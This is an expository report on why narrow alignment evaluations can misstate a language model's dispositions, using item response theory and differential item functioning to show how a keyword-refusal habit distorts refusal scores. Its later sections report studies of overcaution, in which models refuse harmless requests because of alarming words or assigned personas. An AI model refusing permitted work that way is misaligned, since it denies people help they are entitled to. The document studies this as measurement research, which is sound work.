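# When narrow behavioral evaluations misstate a model's general dispositions

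## What an alignment evaluation claims about a model

An alignment evaluation is a set of prompts and scoring rules that developers and auditors use to judge how a language model tends to behave. Some test honesty, others test how the model handles dangerous requests, and most produce a single number. Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 harmful prompts, and the auditor reports that it has a strong tendency to refuse harmful requests. The auditor is then making a claim about more than those 100 prompts, because readers will expect the model to refuse harmful requests that weren't among them.

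Measurement researchers split an inference of this kind into data, claim and warrant. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, applied this scheme to HarmBench, a public collection of harmful prompts. In the auditor's case, the data are the 100 responses, each marked pass or fail. The claim is that the model has a lasting tendency to refuse harmful requests. The warrant, which links the data to the claim, is the assumption that this tendency produced the refusals. Stewart and colleagues regard the warrant as the weak part of the inference.

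A model could also score 95 if it has learned to refuse any prompt containing an alarming word such as "bomb" or "poison", and 95 of the 100 prompts happen to contain one. On prompts outside the test, it would help someone who asks, in bland language, how to talk an elderly relative out of their savings, and it would refuse a parent who asks which houseplants are poisonous.

An item is one prompt together with its scoring rule. A trait is a lasting tendency of the model, such as honesty, which an auditor infers from many responses and cannot observe directly. A heuristic is a general habit of responding that can produce the rewarded answer without the trait. On a congruent item the heuristic gives the rewarded answer; on an opposed item it gives the unrewarded one. For the keyword habit the possibilities are these:

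| Prompt | Rewarded answer | Answer the habit gives | Kind of item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming words | Refuse | Refuse | Congruent |
| Harmful, bland words | Refuse | Help | Opposed |
| Harmless, alarming words | Help | Refuse | Opposed |
| Harmless, bland words | Help | Help | Congruent |

The auditor's set has 95 items from the top row and five from the row below it. But whether an item is congruent or opposed depends on the heuristic being tested. If the suspected heuristic were refusing everything, all 100 items would be congruent, and a model that refused everything would score 100.

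A response matrix is a table with a row for each model, a column for each test item and a scored response in each cell. Stewart and colleagues built one covering 81 models and 398 HarmBench items from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard. The scoring rule affects such a table more than one might expect. Two language models had judged every response on a five-point scale, and Stewart and colleagues counted a pass only where both gave the top mark, so a mostly safe answer with one doubtful sentence counted as a failure.

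### Capability, propensity and disposition

Most tests of language models concern capability, or what a model can do. Alignment evaluations mainly concern propensity, which Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) explain informally in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* as what a system tends to do. Psychological tests for humans are divided in a similar way. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of attempts to apply psychological measurement to these models, distinguishes cognitive tests, where a higher score means better performance, from personality tests, which measure typical behavior. It also separates lasting traits from temporary states. Ye and colleagues use a model's "personality" or "values" to mean systematic patterns in its responses, and they make no claim about inner experience. "Trait" has the same limited sense here.

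A system can be capable of a task and still do it badly because of a propensity. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that is good at assigning staff to tasks but lets gender or age influence whom it picks. It can find the best allocation when those factors are absent, so its poor results with real staff come from a propensity. An evaluation can also mistake incapacity for a propensity. If a harmful request arrives in a cipher that a weak model cannot decode, the model gives no dangerous help, and a careless scoring rule records a refusal.

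A propensity is a kind of disposition, which means it is defined by what would happen under certain conditions. A glass is fragile because it would break if someone struck it. Similarly, the claim that "this model tends to refuse harmful requests" is incomplete until someone states which wordings, languages, instructions from the deploying company, and conversation lengths it covers. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, argue that an artificial agent's dispositions become visible only when testers vary the conditions systematically, since a model may refuse a harmful request in one wording and comply after a minor reframing. Their argument is conceptual and includes no experiment, but measurements elsewhere suggest that conditions can matter a great deal.

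*EigenBench* (2025), which proposes a comparative measure of value alignment, tested five language models under each of five personas (neutral, utilitarian, taoist, empathetic and corporate), given as instructions before the conversation. The persona explained 79% of the variation in the 25 resulting scores, and the underlying model explained 21%. *EigenBench* treats the 21% as evidence that models have dispositions that persist across prompts, which seems fair. The exact split deserves less weight because it depends on the choice of personas. More similar personas would presumably have left the model a larger share. Still, one of these models' scores under one persona would have been a poor predictor of its score under another.

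A narrow sample of conditions can misrepresent a disposition even if the auditor scores every response correctly. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues similarly object that evaluations often reduce a propensity to one figure, which then depends on the benchmark's mix of situations. Suppose a model refuses 99% of blunt harmful requests and 59% of those framed as fiction. Scored correctly, the same model would get 95% on a test with nine blunt requests for every fictional one and 79% on a test with equal numbers of each.

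One remedy is to design the evaluation with varied contexts from the start. Romero and colleagues wrote rubrics for 28 propensities, including risk aversion and altruism, and specified ten contexts for each, drawn from high-risk settings such as financial advice and cybersecurity. A language model then generated items for every context. This helps evaluators avoid mistaking a habit that appears only in financial questions for a general tendency, but it offers much less protection against a heuristic that works equally well in all ten contexts.

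### Predicting each response

A percentage also treats all items alike. Refusing 95 clumsy requests earns the same score as refusing 95 prompts written by skilled attackers. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that predict each response separately, from the model's trait level and the properties of the item. Frederic Lord at the Educational Testing Service in the United States, the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch and the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld developed the approach independently in the 1950s and 1960s, and large examinations such as the Graduate Record Examination now rely on it. A common version has two parameters for each item:

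P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability that the model passes the item. θ (theta) is the model's trait level, on a scale that analysts usually set so that the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The item's difficulty, b, is the trait level at which a model passes half the time. Its discrimination, a, is a positive number that determines how sharply the chance of passing rises around b. Exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets.

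If a harmful prompt has difficulty b = −1 and discrimination a = 2, then for a model with an average tendency to refuse (θ = 0), a(θ − b) is 2 and the probability of passing is P = 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or about 0.88. A model at θ = −1 passes half the time because its θ equals the prompt's difficulty. If the discrimination were 0.5 instead, the average model's chance of passing would drop to about 0.62 while the weaker model's would stay at 0.50, so the prompt would distinguish between them much less well.

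Software jointly estimates θ, a and b, which are not observed, from the response matrix by finding values that make the recorded passes and failures likely. The results depend on which models are in the matrix, so Stewart and colleagues limit their findings to the pool they analyzed.

A more serious limitation is that nothing in the formula identifies the trait. Stewart and colleagues distinguish the construct, the attribute a tester means to measure, from the latent dimension, a statistical axis estimated from the responses. If a response matrix contained only congruent items, and the models differed only in how strongly they followed the keyword habit, the two-parameter formula could fit it very well. The analyst would get a clean scale and mistakenly label it "refusal of harm".

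The formula also assumes that a higher trait level always helps. A stronger general inclination to refuse does always help if every prompt is harmful, but not if some are harmless. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues address this with items that have a lower and an upper limit. They multiply a rising curve by a falling one, so that the chance of success is high only when the propensity lies between the limits. In their example, a system must choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average, at $15, but a reckless system chooses the $500 gamble and an overcautious one takes the $10. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the falling curve no longer has any effect and the formula reduces to the ordinary two-parameter one.

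### Comparing equally matched models

One way to test the warrant is to fit the response matrix, and another is to use information from outside it, such as who built each model. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when members of different groups have different chances of passing it despite having the same level of the trait. The idea comes from work on the fairness of educational tests, where the Educational Testing Service has been a leader for decades (Dorans, 2013, *ETS Contributions to the Quantitative Assessment of Item, Test, and Score Fairness*). Pupils who can do the arithmetic in a question about cricket scores may still fail it if they have never seen the game. If pupils of equal mathematical ability pass the question at different rates depending on where they grew up, it is measuring something besides mathematics.

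A difference in group averages does not by itself show differential item functioning (DIF). Suppose that models with a strong tendency to refuse harm pass a certain item 90% of the time and models with a weak tendency pass it 40% of the time, regardless of who built them. If four-fifths of developer A's models have the strong tendency and the rest have the weak one, A's models pass at an average rate of 80%. Developer B's models have the opposite mix and average 50%. This 30-point gap is not DIF, because A's models really do refuse harm more reliably. If instead A's strong models passed at 90% and B's equally strong models at 60%, the item would show DIF.

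An auditor who suspects that models rely on a heuristic can use differential item functioning (DIF) to look for it. If one developer's models rely on the heuristic more than another's, models with equal trait levels should respond differently to the opposed items. The comparison requires a good estimate of the trait to match models on, but that estimate is what the auditor doubts. Stewart and colleagues also stress that a flagged item shows that a difference exists, but not why. The statistics for detecting DIF are covered later in this report.

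### When a score is valid

Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the trait it is supposed to measure. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), a framework for evaluating AI, distinguishes quantities that a tester can measure directly, such as accuracy on textbook linear algebra questions, from constructs such as mathematical reasoning, which a tester can only infer from indicators. Under this framework, a claim needs stronger justification the further it goes beyond what was measured. The claim that a model tends to refuse harmful requests therefore needs much more justification than the claim that it refused 95 of 100 specific prompts, which needs almost none.

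There is dispute over what justifies inferring a model's general disposition from its evaluation score. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The concept of validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the test's outcomes. A mercury thermometer meets both conditions because temperature is real and changes in it move the mercury. Suppose a model scores 95% on a test of whether it refuses harmful requests. Now imagine retraining it to remove its general tendency to refuse harm, while leaving intact its habit of refusing requests that contain certain keywords. If it still scores 95%, the general tendency was not causing the score, even if the two had been closely correlated.

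Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, objects that this standard is too demanding for language models, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning or morality as an internal attribute, beyond producing humanlike behavior. Research on models' internal mechanisms might one day answer this, but Freiesleben finds that its results mostly cover narrow matters such as addition or a single landmark. Freiesleben prefers the older account of Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in which a construct gets its meaning from a network of expected relations to other constructs and to observable behavior, and researchers come to trust a test when its results show the relations the network predicts.

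The educational researchers Messick and Kane developed a third account, in which validity belongs to the interpretation of a score. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) turns Kane's version into a procedure for machine learning, in which evaluators state the exact inference, list the conditions under which it would hold, and then narrow it to what the evidence on those conditions supports. Following this procedure, the auditor might narrow the report's claim to "refuses blunt English requests that contain alarming words".

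Freiesleben's objection is strongest for broad capabilities like reasoning. Refusal is an easier case for Borsboom and colleagues because developers deliberately train models to refuse. Stewart and colleagues argue from this that a refusal tendency could exist and could drive responses, but whether a single tendency does so is an empirical question. Truong and Koyejo (2026), in *AI Measurement Science*, also require that the measured attribute exist and cause the responses. They caution, however, that quite different underlying structures can imply the same observed responses, so the data alone can't establish validity, which requires several kinds of evidence taken together.

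The choice between these accounts matters less to an auditor than the philosophy might suggest. A score that comes from a keyword habit fails under all of them, because the trait does not cause the score, the score will not show the expected relation to refusals of blandly worded harmful requests, and the inference to new prompts lacks support. The causal account has the practical advantage of directing attention to how the model arrived at its answers.

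Builders of evaluations often don't examine whether their tests measure what they are meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 that introduced benchmarks for language models. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity, a generous count that includes papers merely suggesting that their design captured users' intentions better. Of the 445 papers, 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

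These figures are approximate. Where two reviewers coded the same paper, their agreement was moderate (0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and alignment benchmarks made up only 8.1% of the sample. But Bean and colleagues give some reason to think alignment is a hard case. Although 78.2% of the papers defined what they were measuring, 47.8% of those definitions concerned something contested. Alignment benchmarks often fell into that group, and Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as an example. An auditor checking a harmlessness score must first decide which of several traits the word refers to.

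## How a general heuristic distorts a trait score

A keyword habit changes a refusal score by an amount that depends on the strength of the habit and on how many of the test's items reward it. The size of the error is easiest to work out in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing. In log-odds the two-parameter formula is just a(θ − b), and a heuristic adds one term:

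log-odds of passing = a(θ − b) + d·h

Here h is the strength of the heuristic in a given model, and d is the direction of its effect on a given item: +1 on congruent items, −1 on opposed items and 0 on neutral items, where the heuristic favors neither answer. For example, if the heuristic is a preference for answering "no", a request for a paragraph of advice might be neutral.

This is a two-factor case of the logistic factor model in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Discovery*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement. In the general version, each AI model has several latent quantities, and each item has its own weight on each of them. Here the quantities are θ and h, and the weights are a and d.

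### Two models with the same score

Suppose every item has a = 1 and b = 0. Model A has a fairly strong tendency to refuse harm and no keyword habit (θ = 1, h = 0). Model B has an average tendency and a keyword habit (θ = 0, h = 1). On congruent items, both have log-odds of 1, so both pass 73% of the time. On opposed items, A still passes 73% of the time, but B's log-odds fall to −1, so it passes 27% of the time.

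The comparison between them therefore depends on the congruent share of the test, p. Suppose an analyst knows the correct a and b but has never heard of the heuristic, and looks for the value of θ that would produce each model's score. A's estimate is always 1, which is correct. B's true value is always 0, but its estimate isn't:

| Congruent share (p) | A's score | B's score | B's estimated trait | h(2p − 1) |
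|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 73% | 73% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 95% | 73% | 71% | 0.89 | 0.9 |
| 80% | 73% | 64% | 0.57 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 73% | 50% | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| 20% | 73% | 36% | −0.57 | −0.6 |

The last column approximates the error. The heuristic adds h to the log-odds on a share p of the items and subtracts h on the remaining 1 − p, so the average shift is ph − (1 − p)h = h(2p − 1). The curve relating log-odds to the chance of passing is nearly straight over short distances, so the heuristic changes the score about as much as a real increase of h(2p − 1) in θ would. The analyst's formula has no h, so the whole change goes into the trait estimate. If the discrimination is a instead of 1, the approximation becomes h(2p − 1)/a, so the error is larger when items discriminate weakly.

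The approximation gets worse as the heuristic gets stronger. With h = 3 and 80% congruent items, B would score 77% and get an estimate of 1.22, well below the 1.8 that the approximation predicts. If the heuristic is strong enough, a model passes every congruent item and fails every opposed one, so its score equals the share of congruent items regardless of its trait level.

An even split of congruent and opposed items doesn't remove the error completely either. A model with θ = 1 and h = 1 would score 69% on such a test and get a θ estimate of 0.80, because near the top of the curve the heuristic lowers scores on opposed items more than it raises them on congruent ones.

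### What happens when software weights the items

The table treats all items as equally discriminating. Software that estimates discrimination from the responses can do considerably worse. Ackerman and Ma (2024), in *Examining Differential Item Functioning from a Multidimensional IRT Perspective*, restate Wang's (1985) result that when an analyst fits a one-trait model to responses that depend on two quantities, the fitted trait is a weighted mixture of the two. They call this mixture the reference composite, and its weights depend on the items and on how much each quantity varies among the test-takers.

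To apply this result to the keyword example, assume that a = 1 for every item and that θ and h are unrelated and have equal variance across models. The fitted trait then gives θ and h equal weight whenever congruent items are in the majority, even a majority of only 60%. Responses to congruent items follow θ + h and responses to opposed items follow θ − h, and under these assumptions the two are uncorrelated. A single dimension can follow only one of them, so it follows the one that fits more items.

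The opposed items then appear to have zero discrimination. An auditor who routinely deletes items with low discrimination would delete the ones that could expose the habit. The effect is milder if h varies less than θ. If h has half the spread of θ and 80% of the items are congruent, the opposed items would look roughly two-thirds as discriminating as the congruent ones.

The mixture a score reflects also changes with the pool of models, even when the items stay the same. Ackerman and Ma analyze a test with two items, one drawing mainly on the first ability and the other mainly on the second. The fitted scale lies 29 degrees from the first ability's axis in a group that varies more in that ability, and 61 degrees from the same axis in a group that varies more in the second.

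### A heuristic that every model has equally

If h is the same for all models, the software includes it in its estimates of item difficulty. On a congruent item, a(θ − b) + h equals a(θ − (b − h/a)), so the estimated difficulty is lower by h/a. On an opposed item, it is higher by the same amount. The ordinary formula fits perfectly, and the ranking of models stays the same because models with more of the trait still have a better chance on every item.

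Absolute claims about the trait are unreliable in a pool where h = 1 for every model. A model with θ = 0 in that pool passes 73% of congruent items. If a report states that it refuses 73% of harmful requests, the figure is 46 points too high for blandly worded ones. Comparing models from different developers doesn't reveal the error, because they all have the same habit and so show no differential item functioning (DIF).

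These items show no second dimension here because the models don't differ on it, but the same items could show one in another pool of models. Ackerman and Ma describe a mathematics test with story problems written at a fourth-grade reading level. The problems mostly measure mathematics among fifth graders who all read well enough, but they also measure reading among fourth graders, because some of them don't read at that level.

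To detect a shared heuristic, an auditor can write congruent and opposed versions of the same request. If the two versions would otherwise be equally hard, the gap between their estimated difficulties is 2h/a. The auditor has to judge whether they would be equally hard from their content and can't confirm it from the responses, so it also helps to check how the models behave outside the test.

### A heuristic that varies when the items do not

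The situation is worse if h differs between models and every item is equally congruent. With a = 1, the log-odds of passing each item are θ + h − b, so responses depend on θ and h only through their sum. Models A and B have the same chance of passing every item, and so would a model with θ = 3 and h = −2. No analysis of the response matrix can tell these models apart. Adding more congruent items would make the estimate of θ + h more precise but would still not isolate θ.

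This result is exact only when the items have equal discrimination. If discrimination (a) varied across items while the heuristic's effect stayed constant, the items would depend on θ and h in different proportions, and a weak second dimension could appear. An auditor would still struggle to tell which dimension was the trait.

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, is a familiar example of this problem in psychology. According to *Assessing Emotional Intelligence Abilities, Acquiescent and Extreme Responding in Situational Judgment Tests*, it raises the correlations among all items and should produce a single component on which every item loads positively. A real trait measured by good items would produce the same pattern. One common remedy, the random intercept model, adds a second factor with equal weight on all items. According to *Psychometric re-evaluation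 of the locus of control short scale (IE-4)*, this model makes sense only if some items are opposed, or reverse-coded, so that agreement indicates less of the trait.

Group comparisons fail as well. *Clusters of cultures*, a study of survey answers across Europe, cites earlier findings of more acquiescence in Spain, Italy and Greece than in Germany, France and England, and notes that such differences shift the whole scale. Two countries with the same true attitude can therefore get different scores. Similarly, on an all-congruent test, a developer whose models have a strong keyword habit would appear to have trained them to refuse harm more reliably.

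In the Rasch model, the version of item response theory in which all items discriminate equally, adding the same constant to every ability and every item difficulty in a group leaves all the probabilities unchanged (Bechger, Maris and Verstralen, 2010, *A Different View on DIF*). A uniform shift in difficulty therefore can't be distinguished from a difference in average ability, and a DIF analysis can detect only shifts that vary from item to item. To tell the two apart, an auditor needs new opposed items or evidence of behavior elsewhere.

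### Items that differ in congruence

A test that mixes congruent and opposed items can help an auditor detect the heuristic. If θ and h are unrelated across models, the covariance between the log-odds on two congruent items is the variance of θ plus the variance of h. For a congruent and an opposed item, it is the variance of θ minus the variance of h. Items of the same kind therefore correlate more strongly than items of different kinds, and if h varies more than θ, the correlation between kinds is negative.

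*SENNA Inventory for the Assessment of Social and Emotional Skills* found sizable acquiescence among public school students in Brazil. It describes how correlations rise between items worded in the same direction and fall between items worded in opposite directions, and how the analysis usually yields two factors, one for the positive items and one for the negative items.

*Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that an ordinary two-parameter model gives the language model with the higher θ a better chance on every item. It therefore cannot represent two language models that tie on congruent items but differ by 46 points on opposed ones. The paper instead gives each language model and each item a position in a space, and the distance between them contributes to the log-odds.

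When a test has both kinds of item, θ is half the sum of the average log-odds on congruent and opposed items, and h is half their difference. Model A averages 1 on both kinds, so its θ is 1 and its h is 0. Model B averages 1 on congruent items and −1 on opposed ones, so its θ is 0 and its h is 1. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) uses the same additive structure for personality questionnaires. Its signs differ because it works with raw agreement, where the bias always pushes in the same direction and the trait's effect reverses between the two kinds of item.

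The paper uses the same quantities to estimate the share of the variation between respondents that comes from bias. The share is 0 if only the trait contributes, 0.5 if the trait and bias contribute equally, and 1 if the trait does not vary. It concludes that the apparent psychological profiles of language models are largely a product of response bias.

A second dimension can still fail to appear. A test with five opposed items in 100 may contain too little information to reveal it. θ and h may also rise together, perhaps because the same safety training strengthens both. If h were always half of θ, the log-odds would be 1.5θ on congruent items and 0.5θ on opposed ones. The matrix would then have a single dimension, and the opposed items would just look less discriminating.

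The suitable check here is a dimensionality test, which compares the fit of one and two dimensions, followed by a careful reading of the items on each. Finding a second dimension doesn't automatically correct the scores. *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* evaluates the random intercept approach and finds that it doesn't help recover scores free of wording effects.

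### Groups that differ in the heuristic

In the remaining case, the test is mixed and some developers' models rely on the heuristic more than others' do. DIF can then appear, and the standard explanation of DIF in educational testing covers this case.

Shealy and Stout (1991), in *A Procedure to Detect Item Bias Present Simultaneously in Several Items*, distinguish the target ability, which a test is meant to measure, from nuisance determinants, which also affect the answers. They compare a reference group with a focal group, usually the one that the test may disadvantage. Bias arises when the groups differ in a nuisance determinant among people with the same target ability, some items depend on that determinant, and the scoring method carries the biases of those items into the total. In the keyword example, the target ability is θ and the nuisance determinant is h.

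Both of the first two conditions are necessary. If no item depends on h, group differences in h don't affect the answers. If the groups have the same distribution of h at each level of θ, items that depend on h still show no DIF. Ackerman and Ma call this combination a "perfect storm".

Shealy and Stout's formula includes the correlation between target and nuisance as well as the groups' average levels of h, so comparing those averages isn't enough. Suppose two developers' models have the same average h, but the reference developer's models average one unit higher on θ, and θ and h correlate at 0.5 within each group. Among models with equal θ, the focal developer's will then average half a unit more h, because they are higher on θ relative to their own group, and models that are higher on θ within a group also tend to have more of the habit.

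If the correlation between the trait and the nuisance ability differs between groups, the direction of the DIF can change along the trait scale. Ackerman and Ma give a case with correlations of 0.8 and 0.2, where the expected difference in the nuisance ability is 0.6θ at trait level θ. One group has the advantage below the average trait level and the other has it above.

Small biases also add up across items. Suppose the focal developer's models have an h of 0.2 and the reference developer's models have an h of 0. Among models with θ = 0, the focal models pass a congruent item 55% of the time and the reference models 50%. With 40 models in each group, the standard error of that difference is about 11 percentage points, so a statistical test on one item would almost certainly miss it. Over 100 congruent items, the same bias would add five points to the focal models' average score. This is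 why Shealy and Stout's procedure tests several suspect items together.

### The matching score can hide the heuristic

An auditor can't match models on the true θ, so they must match them on a score, usually one calculated from the test itself. Suppose the reference models have h = 0 and the focal models have h = 1. If the auditor could match them at a true θ of 0, the reference models would pass half the items of each kind, while the focal models would pass 73% of the congruent items (23 points more) and 27% of the opposed items (23 points fewer).

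If the auditor matches models on a score from a test with 80% congruent items, the focal models with θ = 0 appear to have θ = 0.57. The auditor then compares them with reference models whose true θ is 0.57, which pass 64% of both congruent and opposed items. The gap shrinks to 9 points on congruent items and grows to 37 on opposed ones. If the matching score came only from congruent items, the gaps would be 0 and 46 points, so the heuristic would look like the trait and the opposed items would look defective.

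Ackerman and Ma report a simulation by Ackerman and Evans (1994) that shows how much the choice of matching score matters. It used two groups with opposite strengths and 30 items, ranging from almost entirely dependent on a valid skill to almost entirely dependent on an invalid one. When the researchers matched test-takers on the number of correct answers, their tests always flagged items 1–9 and 22–30, at the two ends of the range. When they matched on the valid skill alone, the tests always flagged items 9–30. When they matched on both skills, no item showed differential item functioning. Real auditors can't match on both skills because they don't know either skill level.

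Shealy and Stout's method therefore requires a "valid subtest", a set of items that measure only the target. They treat choosing these items as a question of construct validity that requires expert opinion or data at least partly from outside the test. In DIF analysis, such items also serve as anchor items, which the analyst assumes are free of DIF in order to put both groups on one scale.

Bechger and colleagues show why the choice of anchor matters with an invented arithmetic test of three items, given to primary and secondary school pupils. The difference in difficulty between items 2 and 3 is the same in both groups, but the difficulty of item 1 relative to them changes. An analyst could anchor on items 2 and 3 because they form the larger unchanged set, or on item 1 because curriculum experts expect both groups to find it easy. The two analyses fit the data equally well, but with the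 same pass mark, half of the second group passes under one and about 10% under the other.

The keyword example has the same ambiguity. If the two developers' models have equal average θ and differ by 1 in h, anchoring on congruent items puts the focal developer one unit ahead on the trait, and anchoring on opposed items puts it one unit behind. Only anchoring on neutral items correctly shows no difference, and all three analyses fit equally well. A DIF test can show the auditor that the gap between congruent and opposed items differs between developers, but someone has to read the items to decide which set to trust.

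### When the assumptions fail

All of this assumes that the heuristic pushes equally hard on every item. If alarming words trigger it more strongly than bland words, the push might be +h on congruent items and −0.4h on opposed ones. An even split of items would then leave an average push of 0.3h, and model B's estimate would be too high by roughly 0.3. To cancel the heuristic, an item set must balance the strength of the pushes as well as the number of items.

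*Measuring single constructs by single items* casts doubt on whether balancing a questionnaire cancels acquiescence, since positively and negatively worded statements would have to attract equal acquiescence on average. Even when balancing works for the total score, the heuristic still affects individual responses. *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* examined a personality test with equal numbers of forward and reverse items and still needed a separate acquiescence factor to model the items adequately. If some congruent items trigger the heuristic more than others, an auditor can get some information about it even from an all-congruent test.

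The other assumption is that trait and heuristic add up, so that enough of one can outweigh the other. The heuristic might instead work like a switch. Suppose a model applies only the keyword rule to half of all prompts, and on the other half its trait alone gives it a 95% chance of passing. It passes 97.5% of congruent items but only 47.5% of opposed ones, and no increase in the trait could raise its pass rate on opposed items above 50%. Under the additive formula with h = 1, the same trait level would give 87% on opposed items. On an evenly split test the switching model scores 72.5% rather than the 95% its trait alone would give, so balancing the items no longer keeps the heuristic from distorting the score.

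Non-additive responding can also cause DIF between groups that have identical distributions of both quantities. Ackerman and Ma simulated two such groups of 1,000 test-takers. On four of 30 items, one group could make up for weakness in one skill with strength in the other, while the second group needed both skills. Over 100 repetitions, DIF tests flagged three of these items 65% to 85% of the time. The fourth discriminated too weakly for the tests to flag it reliably. Ackerman had earlier found that this kind of DIF persists even after matching on both skills.

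DIF can also occur without a hidden second quantity. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *Different Kinds of DIF* (2002), imagine a questionnaire that measures height and includes the statement "I would do well on a basketball team". Women agree more often than men of the same height because they compare themselves with other women. The item shows DIF even though height is the only attribute involved. Asking language models whether they are more cautious than other assistants could create the same problem if their developers trained them with different assistants in mind.

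In *Does DIF signal a lack of essential unidimensionality?*, Wu objects that researchers often attribute DIF to an extra dimension when they have shown only that group membership affected the answers. Explanations invented after items are flagged are also unreliable. Ackerman and Ma recall that item writers at a large testing company found some flagged items very hard to explain. *A multidimensionality-based DIF analysis paradigm* proposes starting with a hypothesis about the second dimension and testing bundles of items that should share it. Before looking at any responses, an auditor testing for the keyword habit would label each item congruent or opposed and predict which developer's models will do worse on the opposed bundle.

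## Heuristics that overlap with refusal and honesty items

Experiments on language models have found several heuristics that can produce the rewarded answer on refusal and honesty items, and have roughly estimated their strength. A weak heuristic may distort a score too little to be worth investigating.

### Refusing because of the wording

Alarming words do make models refuse harmless requests, but the evidence doesn't show that wording matters more than harm. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) tested harmful and harmless prompts with and without alarming words. One small model refused every harmful prompt regardless of wording, 59% of harmless prompts with alarming words and 8% without. On average, harm raised its refusal rate by 66.5 points and alarming words raised it by 25.5, with the wording effect coming entirely from harmless prompts. The words might also push the model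 toward refusing harmful prompts, but its refusal rate there was already 100% and couldn't rise. A second model refused 66% of harmful prompts with alarming words, 59% of harmful prompts without them and 12% of harmless prompts with them.

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured how single words affect refusal in eight open-weight models. Adding an unrelated harm word to the end of each of 130 prompts that all eight had answered raised refusal by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. When an added word made one of the models refuse a harmless prompt, its reply treated the word as part of the request 98.6% of the time, so that model may have been refusing what it took to be a different request rather than reacting to the keyword by reflex.

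Replacing a word with a synonym is a cleaner test because the request should stay the same. When Zhang and colleagues did this to harmless prompts that the models tended to refuse, refusal fell by 3 to 28 points. Replacing an unimportant word in the same prompts changed refusal by at most 2 points. On harmful prompts, the synonyms lowered refusal by 8 to 23 points, which presumably left most refusals in place. Two language models, but no human annotators, checked that each synonym preserved the meaning.

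The swap was possible on only 64% of the harmful prompts. For about a quarter, there was no synonym without harmful associations. This helps explain why congruent items are so common in tests of refusal, since the ordinary words for some harms are themselves alarming.

An auditor's own list of alarming words may also be a poor guide to what triggers refusal. Zhang and colleagues ranked tens of thousands of words by how strongly each pushed a model toward refusal, and sexual terms and slurs ranked above weapons. For one model, "bomb" was at the 97th percentile in one ranking and at the 70th in another that used different prompts. Only 60 words were in the top 1% for all eight models. An item can therefore be congruent for one model and close to neutral for another.

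### How training produces the habit

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained four models on the same 256 harmful requests but varied the form of the refusals. In one version, each response opened with a stock phrase, such as an apology, and then explained the problem. In another, it gave only the explanation. They then tested the models on two sets of harmful requests and two sets of harmless requests that sound harmful, such as a question about blowing up a balloon.

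With stock phrases, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 2% of the requests in each harmful set. With explanations only, it complied with 2% and 6%. On a test made up of harmful requests, the two versions would look almost equally safe. But on the look-alikes, the stock-phrase version complied with 39% and 41%, and the explanation-only version with 71% and 60%. Even the stock-phrase version distinguished harm from wording to some extent, since it failed to comply with 98% of the harmful requests but only about 60% of the look-alikes.

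Kim and Kim also tied the stock phrase to single keywords. They trained five further versions, each of which used the phrase only in the 51 or so responses to requests containing one chosen word, and tested them on 50 harmless questions per word:

| Word in the harmless question | Compliance, no stock phrases | Compliance, phrase tied to this word | Compliance, phrase tied to another word |
|---|---|---|---|
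| Drug | 80% | 70% | 80–86% |
| Kill | 82% | 76% | 80–86% |
| Money | 60% | 36% | 42% |
| Steal | 64% | 52% | 64–70% |
| Shoot | 88% | 72% | 88–90% |

Compliance was always lowest for the word that the training had targeted. However, only 6 points of the 24-point drop for "money" are specific to that keyword, because compliance on those questions fell to 42% even when training tied the phrase to another word. Those 6 points amount to three questions out of 50. The effect is clearest for "shoot". About 51 training examples were enough to create a fairly modest habit.

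Phrases other than refusals can also lower compliance. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every explanation, compliance on the look-alikes fell from 71% to 44% and from 60% to 46%. They suggest that repeated phrasing encourages a model to associate its response with surface features of the request.

### Refusing because of the person or the subject

Models sometimes refuse a request because of the persona they have been assigned. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave 16 open-weight models 15 personas defined by gender, race, religion or disability, and asked them to do harmless text classification tasks, using nine phrasings of the instructions. On average, the models refused 14.68% of the time when rating offensiveness, 5.64% when rating politeness and 1.37% when judging whether one sentence followed from another.

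Differences between models were much larger. Llama2-13B refused 87.36% of the offensiveness prompts and Llama3.2-3B 0.10%. Adding a persona raised refusal rates by 12 to 17 percentage points in four of the 16 models, but six others refused less than 0.4% of the time on this task even with a persona. Open-ended instructions also drew more refusals. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier work overestimated the effect of personas, partly because the choice of model and task matters so much. They also counted replies in which a model only said that, as an AI, it had no opinions, so some of the refusals have little to do with safety.

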